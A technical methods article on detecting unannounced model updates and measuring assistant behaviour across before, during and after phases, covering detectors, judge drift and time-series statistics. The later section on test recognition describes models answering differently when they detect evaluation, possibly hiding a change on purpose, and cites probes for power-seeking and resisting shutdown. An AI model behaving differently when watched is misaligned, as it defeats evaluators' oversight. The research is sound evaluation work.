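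Ties are useful because a low temperature magnifies small differences. If the model's internal score for one token exceeds the other's by δ, and the temperature is τ, the model picks the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−δ/τ)).

Suppose a slight change to the weights moves δ from 0 to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which would take an enormous number of requests to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises from 50% to over 99.99%. Without a tie, lowering the temperature makes the change harder to detect, because the leading token is chosen every time both before and after the change. The paper proves more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio goes to infinity for almost any small change if there is a tie, and to zero if there is none.

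To find border inputs, an observer sends very short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Of 131 commercial endpoints, 73% had at least one border input among the first thousand prompts. The observer then sends five border inputs 50 times each to build a reference, and every later check needs only three answers per input.

The simplest rule, raising an alarm whenever one of the two tokens is missing, would give too many false alarms with three answers, because an unchanged fifty-fifty input gives the same token three times with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%. The researchers instead measure how far the proportions have moved and average over the inputs. For an input with two possible tokens, this distance is the change in the share of either one. It averages 0.25 for an unchanged fifty-fifty input, because three answers are so few, and 0.5 for an input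 that now gives only one of its two tokens. On live endpoints, they reported a change only if the average stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least another four.

On TinyChange, border inputs reached an AUC of 0.90 for $2.20 a year. The next best text-only method was the kernel test run at temperature zero, which reached 0.88 for $67, about thirty times as much.

| Method | What it needs from the API | Cost of hourly checks for a year | AUC on TinyChange |
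|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel test | Text | $146 | 0.67 |
| Kernel test at temperature zero | Text, control of temperature | $67 | 0.88 |
| Border inputs | First token, control of temperature | $2.20 | 0.90 |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | $0.14 | 0.92 |

The first and last rows come from the 2025 paper, which used five models, and the middle two from the 2026 paper, which used nine, so small differences in AUC mean little. The same research group designed both of the cheap methods and the benchmark. Outside the benchmark, the group monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in the public changelog of the host Together AI, which on 29 January had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model twice the size. This confirms that the method can detect a wholesale replacement on a commercial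 endpoint, but the evidence that it can detect subtle changes comes from the benchmark.

### Dating the phases

Suppose the provider in the invented example never announced its update. An observer who wrongly put the start of the B phase at day 13 would count two days of the new version in the baseline, which would then average (10 × 12 + 2 × 21) / 12 = 13.5%. The estimated increase from the baseline to the B phase would shrink from 9 points to 7.5. The problem is much worse when testing is occasional. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same API name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Two measurements can't show when in those two months the behaviour changed, or whether it changed more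 than once.

A detector that runs every hour can narrow down when a change happened. In their log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues compared each block of 24 hourly samples with the next, so the statistic was highest when the boundary between the two blocks fell at the change. The observer has to wait a day for the second block to fill, but can then date the change to within hours.

An alarm can come some time after the change that triggered it. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, built a monitor that sends 800 short requests at a time and adds up the evidence until it crosses a threshold. In trials on a model they controlled, the monitor detected a new model family, a new version, quantization and different serving software at the next hourly check, but took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7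 to 0.6. When the evidence has built up slowly before an alarm, the observer should go back through the detector's data to find where the shift began, and leave any days that remain uncertain out of both phases.

### Why the behaviour score should not set the boundary

Dating the update from the behaviour itself, instead of using the detector, makes the argument circular. If the rate of agreement jumps on day 11, the observer uses that jump both to infer that the update arrived that day and to show that the update had an effect.

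Random variation alone is enough to produce a bias, as a made-up case shows. Suppose the assistant never changes and always has a 12% chance of agreeing with each of the 200 daily probes. The daily rate then has a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, and a ten-day average one of about 0.73. An observer with a 50-day record believes, wrongly, that an update was live for ten days beginning on day 11, 21 or 31. If the observer fixes on one of these blocks beforehand, the expected difference between it and the other 40 days is zero. If the observer picks whichever block has the highest average, the expected difference is

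1.25 × 0.846 × 0.73 ≈ 0.8 points,

where 0.846 is the expected maximum of three standard normal variables, and the factor of 1.25 arises because removing the highest block lowers the average of the rest. So the observer should expect to find an effect of 0.8 points where none exists, which is about the standard error of the comparison. A one-sided significance test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time would give them 14 or 15% of the time. With every day in the record as a possible boundary, the bias would be larger still.

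A bias of 0.8 points would not explain a rise of 9. For large jumps, the more serious problem is that the score cannot show that there was an update at all. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that eight runs on a dated GPT-4o snapshot averaged 1.176 on its main measure in May 2026, and that eight identical runs in June all gave exactly zero. The paper concludes that "the only plausible explanation is a silent model update". Chance can't account for a gap that size, and the researchers checked that their protocol and the model's name had not changed. But the zeros might also have come from a change in answer format that stopped the scoring code from reading the answers. An independent detector running in both months could have shown whether the model's output had also shifted on unrelated requests.

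Smaller signs are even harder to interpret. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) saw a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 pass all their tests one day and fail one the next. They thought this suggested an unannounced infrastructure change, but they ran each prompt only three to five times and acknowledge elsewhere that ordinary randomness can look the same as a change by the provider.

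A separate detector avoids the bias because it uses different requests. If the update has no effect on agreement, a run of unusually high scores is no more likely after the detector's alarm than at any other time, so the expected difference between phases is again zero. This works only if the observer chooses the detector's rule in advance and sticks to it. If the detector raises three alarms and the observer picks the one nearest the jump in the score, the bias returns. A date from the provider's log or changelog is better still, provided the observer didn't search the changelog for an entry to match the jump.

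### Other changes during a phase

Once the observer has dated the phases, the same detector should find no changes between the boundaries. In their log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for over four months. They counted a change only if the statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Under this strict rule, they found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, an endpoint has a 7% chance of at least one suspected change during a 30-day study. The eight changes on 53 endpoints in the border-input study imply a chance of about 18%.

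Both figures are well below the rate assumed earlier to estimate the chance of a double coincidence, which was one unrelated change every 30 days. But they are probably too low for a public assistant, because nearly all of the 37 changes affected open models served through an API, without the system prompts, classifiers and routers of a consumer product. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes in a combined 6.9 years of tracking, while Fireworks averaged 2.2 a year, so an observer should measure the rate for the system being monitored rather than use an average.

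An alarm within a phase does not necessarily ruin a study. Suppose the detector finds a second change on day 15. The observer can compare the rate of agreement on days 11–14 with the rate on days 15–20. If both are close to 21%, the second change probably had little effect on agreement, although with so few days a difference of three or four points could go unnoticed. If the rate was 12% before the second change and 25% after it, the second change is more likely than the update to explain the increase.

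The detector cannot show that the update was the only change at the boundaries between phases. The observer expects an alarm on day 11, and if the provider also loosened a classifier in the same hour, the two changes would produce a single alarm. This check therefore misses the most dangerous kind of coinciding change, one that begins and ends with the update, and only the provider's records can rule it out.

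### Whether A2 is the same system as A1

An observer can use a detector to compare A2 directly with A1. This needs planning, because nobody can collect reference answers from the old version once the provider has replaced it. The reference answers should also span several days of A1, so that they include the normal variation between servers.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that suits this purpose because it works against a stored reference and needs only text. The paper is concerned with resellers who might substitute a cheaper model. The test repeatedly asks the model to choose from a short list of options, such as numbers, letters or colours. Models choose some options much more often than others, and the frequencies form a fingerprint. A check uses five questions and 250 requests and costs between $0.003 and $0.048. The test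 had high detection rates across 240 pairings of 16 models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5. These were all substitutions of one model for another, though, and a rollback that leaves a slightly different version in place is harder to detect.

If the test finds no difference between A1 and A2, they may be the same or the test may be too weak. To tell which, the observer should also compare A1 with B, using the same number of requests. If the test easily separates A1 from B but finds no difference between A1 and A2, the provider probably restored something very close to the old version. If it cannot separate A1 from B, its failure to separate A1 from A2 is not evidence that they are the same. Comparing the first half of A1 with the second half is also worthwhile, because it shows how often the test reports a difference in an unchanged system.

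A match in this test makes it less likely that the rate of agreement returned to 12% in A2 because two errors happened to cancel out, but it can't prove that every part of the system has returned to its earlier state. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a model under a fixed version name behaved differently in June and August. When the researchers tried to recover the June conditions, the model reasoned before answering on every run, compared with 59% of runs in June. One component of the bias they were measuring had halved, while a related one had stayed exactly the same.

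### What an alarm leaves open

A detector can show that the answers changed, but not what changed or why. Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about suspected changes they had found in their log-probability study. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details.

Behaviour can also change for reasons that a user would not call an update, such as a move to different hardware. In December 2025 the monitor built by Leshin and colleagues raised an alarm about a model hosted by Parasail, and the company confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. The month before, the monitor had raised an alarm at nearly every check of the same model at DeepInfra, but none at Moonshot, the model's developer. With alarms as frequent as DeepInfra's, an observer could not tell which one was caused by an update.

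The size of a detected difference is also a poor guide to its importance. Gao and colleagues compared their measure of the distance between versions with the difference in accuracy on a set of programming problems. Distance explained about 39% of the variation in that difference (R² = 0.392). A move to new hardware could change thousands of word choices without making the assistant any more likely to agree with a false statement.

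The check can also miss a change that matters. The letter "x" is harmless and gives the assistant no reason to search the web, so a looser safety classifier or a new search tool could leave the reply unchanged. A new system prompt is easier to detect because it precedes every request. To test the classifier and the tools, an observer can add requests that the classifier only just allows or blocks, and others that require each tool, though answers based on a web search will also vary as the search results change.

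Log-probability tracking and border inputs need settings that a chat window normally lacks, so an observer studying the chatbot may have to run them on the API, which may change on different days from the chatbot. Methods that need only text can run in the chatbot, but they require more requests. Some of this work may also breach the terms of service, since Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking or have terms that could be read as restricting it.

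### Gradual rollouts

Providers can release an update to a fraction of requests at first and increase it over several days. If the fraction is π, an observer's answers come from the mixture

(1 − π) × old version + π × new version.

At π = 20%, the rate of agreement in the invented example would be 12 + 0.2 × 9 = 13.8%, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary daily variation. Detectors also work less well on mixed answers. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a quantized model into those of the original, and when the quantized share fell to 20%, the kernel test did no better than chance.

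Suppose the provider raised the new version's share of requests from 20% to 80% in equal steps over days 11 to 14 and completed the rollout on day 15. An observer who counted all ten days as the B phase would get an average of 19.2% and an effect of 7.2 points. Leaving out the four rollout days gives the correct effect of 9 points. To identify those days, the observer can use an extension of the method by Miao and colleagues, which estimates the share of requests going to each of two models from their separate fingerprints. After the B phase, the observer can take the old version's fingerprint from the A1 phase and the new version's from the end of the B phase, then estimate the shares for the days in between. So far, they have tested the extension only in simulations where the share stays constant while the observer collects the answers.

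The estimate also assumes that each request has the same chance of reaching the new version. If the provider moves whole accounts at a time, an observer with one account will see a clean switch, possibly days before or after most users do. Running the probes from several accounts would reveal this, and the observer could then date the B phase separately for each account.

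## Measuring behaviour on the same scale in every phase

Knowing the dates of each phase is of little use unless a score of 12% means the same thing on day 5, day 15 and day 25. The observer should therefore keep everything they control the same for all thirty days, but leave anything the provider controls as an ordinary user would find it, since a change there may be part of the update.

When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, someone testing at the default would have measured the change that users experienced, but someone who had set the effort to high for every test would have missed it. Testing at the default supports a claim about the update as shipped, while fixing the effort supports a claim about everything in the update except the new default. An observer with enough resources should run both kinds of test.

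### What the observer can hold fixed

The first concern is the wording of the probes. In a talk on evaluating language models, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) list prompt sensitivity first among the hard problems, because a result may reflect a prompt's wording rather than anything lasting about the model. They also list contamination, where test questions get into a model's training data, which is a good reason to keep the probes private.

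An observer who uses the API should also fix the temperature, the maximum answer length and any system prompt of their own. They need a rule for missing answers too. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan describes a model that reasoned until it ran out of tokens on 55 of 790 probes under one condition and on none under another. Suppose the invented assistant agrees with 24 of 200 statements on a day when it fails to answer 20. Its rate of agreement is 12% if the observer counts the missing answers as not agreeing, and 13.3% if they are left out. Either rule is defensible, but switching between them would change the measured rate even if the assistant's behaviour stayed the same.

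Each probe also needs a fresh session with memory off. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT's temporary chats for this.

### Time of day and day of the week

A provider under heavy load might save computing power, for example by sending some requests to a quantized model, so answers could vary with the time of day. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, looked for such variation by sending one physics question to a fixed snapshot of GPT-4o ten times every three hours for almost three months. They report daily and weekly rhythms that account for about 20% of the variance in the average score, and advise researchers to collect data over whole weeks.

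The evidence for these rhythms is weaker than it sounds. Individual answers, scored from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten answers from a steady model would have a variance of about 0.26²/10, or 0.0068. The study's published figures imply that the real averages had a variance of about 0.0069, so a rhythm could account for very little of it. The researchers also found six significant peaks, but they tested about 88 frequencies, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, so a model with no rhythm should produce about four.

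Other measurements suggest that day-to-day variation is small. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) describes five days of tests in which GPT-4.1 responded faster at the weekend but performed at about the same level. *GardenBench* (2026) tracked several models daily in the second half of August 2026 and found slight fluctuations with no consistent trend. Such fluctuations can still reverse a close comparison, as when GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 on 17 August but lost to it on 23 and 26 August.

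Using whole weeks for each phase is still a simple precaution. If day 1 of the invented study is a Monday, the baseline contains two weekend days and each later phase contains three. An assistant that agreed 5 points more often at weekends would then show a false increase of half a point. Phases of fourteen days would remove this error. The observer should also spread the probes over the same hours every day, because testing at night in one phase and during office hours in the next would make any daily rhythm look like an effect of the update.

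### When the judge changes

A judge that is itself an AI model can change the score while the assistant's answers stay the same, a problem that Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, call evaluator-replacement ambiguity. Suppose the assistant always agrees with 12% of the false statements, and the judge labels every answer correctly until day 11. An update to the judge then makes it mistake politeness for agreement in one in ten of the other answers. The measured rate becomes

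0.12 + 0.88 × 0.10 = 0.208,

or about 21%. If nobody reverses the judge's update, the rate stays there in A2, and the observer has at least a hint that something is wrong. The risk is greater for an observer who saves trouble by using the assistant as its own judge. The provider's release and rollback then change the judge on exactly the days that separate the phases, and the record could read 12, 21 and 12 even though the answers to the probes never changed.

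Real changes of judge can shift scores by this much. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had different models mark the same 977 Brazilian exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked them 45 points higher than Sonnet 4, but Sonnet 4.6 marked them 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, so an observer cannot assume that newer judges are stricter. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as a judge, and some average scores rose by as much as 7 points out of 100. Telling the original judge to mark more strictly lowered one average by 23 points.

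Li's remedy is a set of *anchors*, fixed answers that people have already scored. The current judge scores some of them again at regular intervals. An update to the assistant can't affect the anchors, so a shift in their scores must come from the judge. The method needs a fair number of anchors. With 200 anchors and one anchor check for every five new answers, Li detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs on one dataset. With 50 anchors and one check for every twenty answers, the detection rate was 7%. Sunkavalli found that marking 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes in the study, but the smallest change, 19 points, needed about 100 essays.

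Correcting for a changed judge is harder than detecting one. Sunkavalli could remove the 133-point shift, on average, by measuring it on 100 anchor essays and subtracting it. But the judges would still disagree about individual essays, and some changes cannot be corrected at all. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of open models score the same research proposals. After the step from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, the newer model gave the same score to 93% of the proposals. It still wrote comments specific to each proposal, but its scores could no longer be used to tell good proposals from bad ones.

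### Scoring all the answers together

The observer can avoid most of this by saving every answer and scoring them all at the end. In the invented study, the observer would put the 6,000 answers in random order, remove the dates and phase labels, and have one version of one judge score them in a single run. Scores made along the way are fine for checking how the study is going, but they should not go into the final comparison.

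Random order protects against a change of judge during the scoring run. If the provider updates the judge halfway through, about half the answers from each phase will be scored before the change and half after it. An assistant that agreed 12% of the time throughout would score about 16.4% in every phase, and this error would not look like an effect of the assistant's update. An open model running on the observer's own computer is safer still, because nobody else can update it or take it away. Sunkavalli lost one judge midway through the study when its provider restricted access to older models.

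Removing the labels matters most for human judges, who may expect the middle phase to be worse. If an update makes answers shorter or more cheerful, anyone who has read enough of them will still be able to tell which phase they came from.

Joint scoring also doesn't make the judge accurate. Kaplan argues that the errors of a constant judge cancel when it compares two versions. This is right when the versions behave in the same way, but when they differ, the errors usually shrink the difference. If the judge catches a fraction *s* of the answers that agree and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of those that do not, then

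measured difference = (s − f) × true difference.

Kaplan's judge of medical advice flagged 77% of answers known to be harmful and none of the correct ones. With those error rates, a true effect of 9 points would be measured as 6.9. The formula also assumes that *s* and *f* are the same for both versions. Yang and colleagues found that even their stronger judges kept some preference for longer answers, so an update that changes the length of answers could also change the judge's error rates. The observer can check for this by having a person score a random sample of answers from each phase.

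### How precise the averages are

A rate *p* based on *n* independent answers has a 95% margin of error of about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

At a measured rate of 12%, the margin of error is 4.5 percentage points for a day's 200 answers and 1.4 points for the 2,000 answers in a phase. The margin for the phase is too small if answers from neighbouring days tend to be similar.

Using the same probes in every phase makes comparisons more precise. Take days 10 and 11, when the assistant agreed with 24 and then 42 of the 200 statements. If the observer treats these as two unrelated samples, the difference is 9 points with a margin of 7.2. But suppose 18 of the 24 statements are also among the 42. Then 24 statements went from disagreement to agreement, 6 went the other way and 170 stayed the same. Statements that stayed the same add no noise to the comparison, and the margin falls to

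1.96 × √((30/200 − 0.09²)/200) ≈ 0.052,

or 5.2 points. Without pairing, the observer would need about 380 probes a day to do as well. The gain depends on the answers being consistent. If only 5 statements appeared on both lists, about what chance would produce, pairing would make no difference.

Paraphrases have the opposite effect. Suppose the 200 probes are really 40 false statements in five wordings each. An assistant that accepts a myth in one wording will often accept it in the others, so the answers contain less information than answers to 200 separate statements. If *m* is the number of wordings and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same statement, paraphrasing multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With five wordings and a correlation of 0.5, that factor is 3, and the day's margin grows from 4.5 points to 7.8. In Kaplan's data, paraphrases multiplied the variance of some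 comparisons by as much as three.

Sending the same statements every day creates a similar problem. Suppose the assistant accepts 24 of the 200 statements on one baseline day and accepts 16 of those 24 again on any other. Most of the variation then lies between statements. The ten-day average has a margin of only 0.9 points as a measure of how the assistant treats these 200 statements, but about 3.7 points as an estimate for false statements in general. Reducing the larger margin would require more statements, because more days would hardly change it.

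### Testing the measurement itself

Kaplan (October 2026) checks whether a set of probes gives consistent results, and then whether it gives the right results in cases where the answer is already known. Most of the probes come in families, each made up of one question in six wordings. Thirty families test *self-interest*, which is whether a model seeks more resources or influence than its task requires. Another thirty test whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and 35 single questions test whether it refuses harmful requests. A separate model sorts the replies into categories, and the score is the percentage of replies in the category that Kaplan counts as aligned, such as declining the extra resources.

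A *same-version test* checks the scale against itself. Each of 40 model set-ups answered every probe twice, so any difference between its two scores was noise. On self-interest, the scores typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. The invented observer could do the same test by comparing odd and even days in A1. A gap of more than about 3 points would suggest that the answers vary more than the simple formula assumes.

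To study models with known weights, Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on 6,000 answers to medical questions. He varied the share of subtly harmful answers, which he calls the *dose*, from 0% to 100%. Every dose involved the same amount of training, so comparing a dose with the 0% version isolates the effect of the harmful content. A comparison with the original model would also include the side effects of training on good medical advice. After training on correct answers alone, Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points.

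Kaplan also measured where the noise came from. When the judge scored 600 replies a second time, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. Its inconsistency accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability in the main self-interest comparisons, and the models' own randomness accounted for most of the rest. Adding questions would therefore improve precision more than using a better judge. This finding assumes the judge stays the same, so it doesn't show that changing the judge between phases is safe.

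The smallest shift that a test will detect 80% of the time is about 2.8 times the standard error of the comparison. On self-interest, this was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and between 6.5 and 11 points for Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off, whose answers varied more. Halving the smallest detectable shift takes four times as many questions. Using the same multiple of 2.8, and without pairing, the invented observer could detect a shift of about 9 points from one day in each phase, or about 3 points from ten independent days in each.

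When Kaplan found no shift, he reported how large a shift the test could have missed, using the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. An ABA study needs to do the same for A2, the return phase. If the baseline and return phases each have 2,000 independent answers and a rate of 12%, the observer can say that the two rates are within about 1.7 points of each other, which is more informative than saying that the rate "returned to baseline".

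Combining different behaviours in one score can hide a change in one of them. In a preliminary run, fully harmful training moved Qwen's combined score across seven kinds of behaviour by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, although self-interest alone fell by about 18. Kaplan then wrote new questions on self-interest and found a fall of 12 points. Some shrinkage was likely, because he had chosen self-interest after seeing a large result. An observer who tracks several behaviours and reports the one that moved most should also expect a smaller change on retesting, and can check by using new probes.

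### How reasoning hid a change

Qwen3.5-9B can reason before it answers, and Kaplan tested the same fine-tuned versions with reasoning on and off. The table gives the change in the self-interest score, in percentage points, compared with the version trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
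| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the 75% version looked unaffected, and Kaplan could rule out a hidden shift of more than about 3 points. With reasoning off, the same weights scored 30 points lower. Readings of the model's internal activity were consistent with the lower score. At the 75% dose, the power-seeking reading had moved 71% of the way to its full-dose value.

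In a separate run, limiting reasoning to 256 tokens still cut the 75% version's shift from 21 points to 5, even though the model usually reached the limit before it finished reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots also seemed to hide some of the shift, but that result is less certain. Kaplan suggests that the training, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly, or that reasoning allows the original safety training to take effect again. A smaller part of the effect arises because reasoning pushed every version close to the top of the scale, which left little room for differences between them.

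These results come from two models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, and Kaplan produced the shifts himself by fine-tuning. He did not test closed models or any provider's update, and he leaves open whether reasoning hides shifts as much in larger models. If it does, an observer who tests only with reasoning on could miss a change that affects everyone using a faster mode. An update that only shortens reasoning could also expose a tendency from much earlier training. An ABA record would correctly show that the update made the behaviour appear, but the tendency would be older than the baseline.

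### Whether the score measures the behaviour it names

*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early study of changes in ChatGPT, ran into this problem. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several tasks, including identifying whether a number is prime. GPT-4 did far worse on that task in June, and many readers concluded that it had lost mathematical ability.

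In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always "composite". GPT-3.5 had switched the other way. On a test with only primes, a model that always says "prime" gets full marks and one that always says "composite" gets none, even if neither can do the mathematics. The behaviour did change, but Narayanan and Kapoor saw no evidence of lost ability.

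A later version of the paper included composite numbers. AIwire (2023) reports that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. If half the numbers were prime, a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%, so that habit alone cannot explain the 84.0%, but the choice of composites probably can. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every number with a factor below 30, but Chen and colleagues' test included numbers such as 16,450, which is obviously divisible by ten and which GPT-4 classified correctly in March. GPT-4 may have spotted the easy composites and guessed at the hard ones. Narayanan and Kapoor confirmed that by June it had also stopped working through the problem step by step when asked to.

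The study's programming test had a similar flaw. The test counted code as correct only if it ran exactly as the model returned it. The June version of GPT-4 had started adding explanatory text around its code, so it lost marks whether or not the code worked.

Every statement in the invented probe set is false, so it has the same weakness as the list of primes. The score would rise if an update made the assistant say yes to everything, or if it made the assistant more ignorant. Adding 200 true statements would test for the first problem. If agreement with those also rises, the assistant has become more inclined to say yes in general. Asking about the false statements neutrally, without saying that the user believes them, would test for ignorance. If the assistant makes more mistakes there too, it may have lost knowledge. Only an increase that depends on the user's stated belief is good evidence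 of sycophancy.

### ChatGPT-5 in August and October

Kirgis and colleagues found a reversal in a more complicated kind of behaviour in ChatGPT-5. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user for twenty turns, starting from one of fourteen opening messages on subjects such as conspiracies and signs of mania. A dated GPT-5 snapshot graded each reply for harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful ones, such as suggesting professional help. The researchers ran this test through OpenAI's alias gpt-5-chat-latest in early October 2025 and compared the results with those from SpiralBench, an existing benchmark that had used the same openings and alias in mid-August. Harmful behaviours outweighed helpful ones by about ten to one in August, but in October the helpful ones were ahead by a similar margin.

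A change in the measurement is an unlikely explanation, because Kirgis and colleagues made the same comparison for ChatGPT-4o and found roughly equal results in both months. A different simulated user or a more lenient judge should have affected both models. The size of the reversal is harder to interpret because each reply influences the simulated user's next message, so a small early difference can change the rest of the conversation. Without a return phase, the study can't establish what caused the reversal.

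The study also found that testing through the API is a poor substitute for testing the chatbot. Human graders gave ChatGPT-4o an average score of 12.7 for harmful behaviour per turn through the API and 7.4 in the chat window, and it suggested outside help about forty times as often in the chat window. An observer who switched between the API and the chat window from one phase to the next could mistake these differences for an effect of the update.

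### When a model recognises the test

Some models can tell when someone is testing them, and may answer differently as a result. If *r* is the fraction of probes that the assistant recognises as tests, its score is

r × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − r) × (rate with ordinary users).

Suppose the assistant agrees with 24% of ordinary users' false statements, but only 6% when it recognises a test. If the old version recognises two thirds of the probes, its measured agreement rate is 12%. If the update makes it worse at spotting tests, so that it recognises only one sixth of the probes, the measured rate rises to 21%, then returns to 12% after the rollback. The update caused this pattern, but the assistant agreed with 24% of ordinary users' false statements throughout.

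The reverse, in which a real change leaves the score the same, is more worrying. If an update raises the rate with ordinary users from 24% to 36% but also raises recognition from two thirds to four fifths, the score stays at 12%. A return phase does not help in either case, because withdrawing the update also restores the old level of recognition.

Kaplan checked whether his results could be explained by the model recognising the probes as tests. Two AI judges gave the probes an average rating of 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like tests. But the self-interest questions that looked most like tests did not shift more or less than the others, and the condition in which the model mentioned being tested most often, on 75% of probes, produced no shift. These findings make recognition an unlikely explanation. They do not cover a model that hides a change on purpose, and Kaplan notes that an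 outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model appeared to recognise the tests.

An observer can repeat Kaplan's check by comparing the update's effect on the probes that look most like tests with its effect on those that look least like tests. A better check would also include requests from real conversations, used with the users' permission and mixed in from the first day of the baseline. If agreement rises by 9 points on the invented probes but does not change on the real requests, the observer has reason to doubt that the update changed how the assistant treats its users.

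## Statistical tests when one system is measured over time

The observer in the invented example collects 6,000 answers over thirty days. A formula that treats the answers as independent gives an effect of 9 points with a margin of error of about 2. That margin is too small, because neighbouring days tend to resemble each other and because the provider released the update only once. Sending more probes each day would do little to solve the first problem, and it would not add a second release.

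### What ten days are worth

An assistant's rate of agreement can drift for reasons unrelated to the update, for instance because its search results change. If the drift is slow, one high day usually leads to another. This resemblance is called *autocorrelation*. Write *r* for the correlation between neighbouring days, and suppose it falls to r² for days two apart, r³ for days three apart and so on. An average over *n* days is then about as precise as an average over

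n(1 − r)/(1 + r)

independent days. For ten days and a correlation of 0.3, this is 10 × 0.7/1.3, or about 5.4 days. (The formula is an approximation for long series. The exact figure for ten days is 5.8.)

If the daily rate has a standard deviation of 3 points, comparing B with the average of A1 and A2 gives a margin of error of 2.3 points when the days are independent, and about 3.1 when each phase carries only as much information as 5.4 independent days. An effect of 9 points exceeds both margins, but an effect of 2.5 points exceeds only the first. Levin (2026), in *Single-Case Intervention Research in the Health Sciences*, warns that conventional tests err in this direction, finding effects where there are none.

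The size of *r* for an assistant is uncertain. Turner, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, report a median of 0.2 in published series they had reanalysed, with a quarter of the series above 0.6. At 0.6, ten days of measurements give only as much information as 2.5 independent days. The GPT-4o scores that Tschisgale and Wulff collected varied hardly more than chance would produce, so their autocorrelation was probably small. But each score averaged only ten answers, so noise could have hidden slow changes. If an assistant's underlying rate varies with a standard deviation of 1 point and a correlation of 0.8 from day to day, the correlation between the measured rates is about 0.13 with 200 probes a day and about 0.52 with 2,000. This higher correlation removes much of the benefit of the extra probes.

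A short study cannot reliably show from its own data how strongly its measurements are autocorrelated. Turner and colleagues simulated 800 scenarios, with 10,000 data sets for each, and found that every method they tested underestimated autocorrelation in short series. The Durbin-Watson test, the usual check for autocorrelation, detected a true correlation of 0.2 in only 7% of series with 48 points. Several months of measurements of an unchanged system would give a better estimate of *r*.

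### One update, however many answers

Liu and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments*, describe a ride-hailing company that tests a higher fare on 20,000 requests. The company divides the requests into 20 blocks of 1,000 and tosses a coin to set the fare for each block, so it has only 20 independent assignments. The invented ABA record has 6,000 answers in three phases, and none of the phases was assigned by chance.

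Suppose that unrelated causes shift the assistant's rate by a different amount in each phase, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between B and the average of the two A phases then has a standard error of at least 2 × √1.5, or 2.4 points, and a margin of error of at least 4.8 points, even with a million probes a day. The observer cannot estimate the 2 points from the ABA record, because each phase contains only one such shift and the update also changes the rate in the middle phase. A year of ten-day averages would give an estimate, if the provider left the system unchanged for that long.

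### A model with levels and slopes

An *interrupted time series* is a series of measurements with a known event partway through. The analyst fits a line to the measurements before the event, extends it past the event, and compares the extended line with what happened. Turner and colleagues give the standard model for one interruption. Adding a second interruption for the rollback gives

Y(t) = β₀ + β₁t + β₂D(t) + β₃(t − 11)D(t) + β₄R(t) + β₅(t − 21)R(t) + ε(t).

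Here Y(t) is the rate on day *t*. D(t) is 0 before the update and 1 from day 11 onwards, and R(t) is 0 before the rollback and 1 from day 21 onwards. The error ε(t) equals *r* times the previous day's error plus new random noise, which allows for autocorrelation.

| Coefficient | Meaning | Value in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | Baseline level, extended back to day 0 | 12 |
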